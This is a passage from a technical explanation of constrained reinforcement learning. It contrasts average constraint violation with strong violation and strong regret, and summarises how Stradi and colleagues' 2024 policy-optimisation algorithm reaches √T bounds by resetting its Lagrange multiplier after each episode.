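All these bounds for average rewards let steps below the limit offset steps above it. The "zero violation" of the ergodic algorithms also allows this, so it doesn't guarantee that the learner respects the limit at every step. Such offsetting suits a limit on average power, but not a limit on crashes. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, point out that a self-driving car can't compensate for crashes by being overly careful in other episodes.

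In episodic problems, strong violation is the total amount by which the expected cost of the learner's policy exceeds the limit, counting only the episodes in which it does. If a learner alternates between policies that exceed the limit by 1 and fall short of it by 1, the ordinary violation after 1,000 episodes is 0 and the strong violation is 500. Strong regret similarly ignores episodes in which the learner earns more than the best policy that meets the constraints.

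Efroni and colleagues (2020) achieved strong regret and violation of order √T with linear programs over occupancy measures. Müller and colleagues (2024) found a method that improves the policy directly, which usually takes less computation, but their bounds were of order T^0.93. Stradi and colleagues reduced these bounds to order √T, where T now counts episodes.

Their algorithm resets the Lagrange multiplier after each episode instead of adjusting it gradually. If an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost exceeds the limit, the multiplier becomes (L + 1)/ρ, where L is the length of an episode and ρ is again the slack. Otherwise the multiplier is zero, so the learner isn't rewarded for falling below the limit. Because the multiplier can jump after every episode, the algorithm chooses policies with a method designed for rewards that an adversary may change.

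The same measure doesn't work for single steps in one long run. In the star example, every step at leaf 1 exceeds the allowance by 1, so the optimal plan has a step-by-step strong violation of about T/2. A learner could avoid this only by never staying at leaf 1, and it would then get no reward. Limiting the running total is less restrictive. In the run above, z never exceeds 73, although the learner spends almost half its time at leaf 1.
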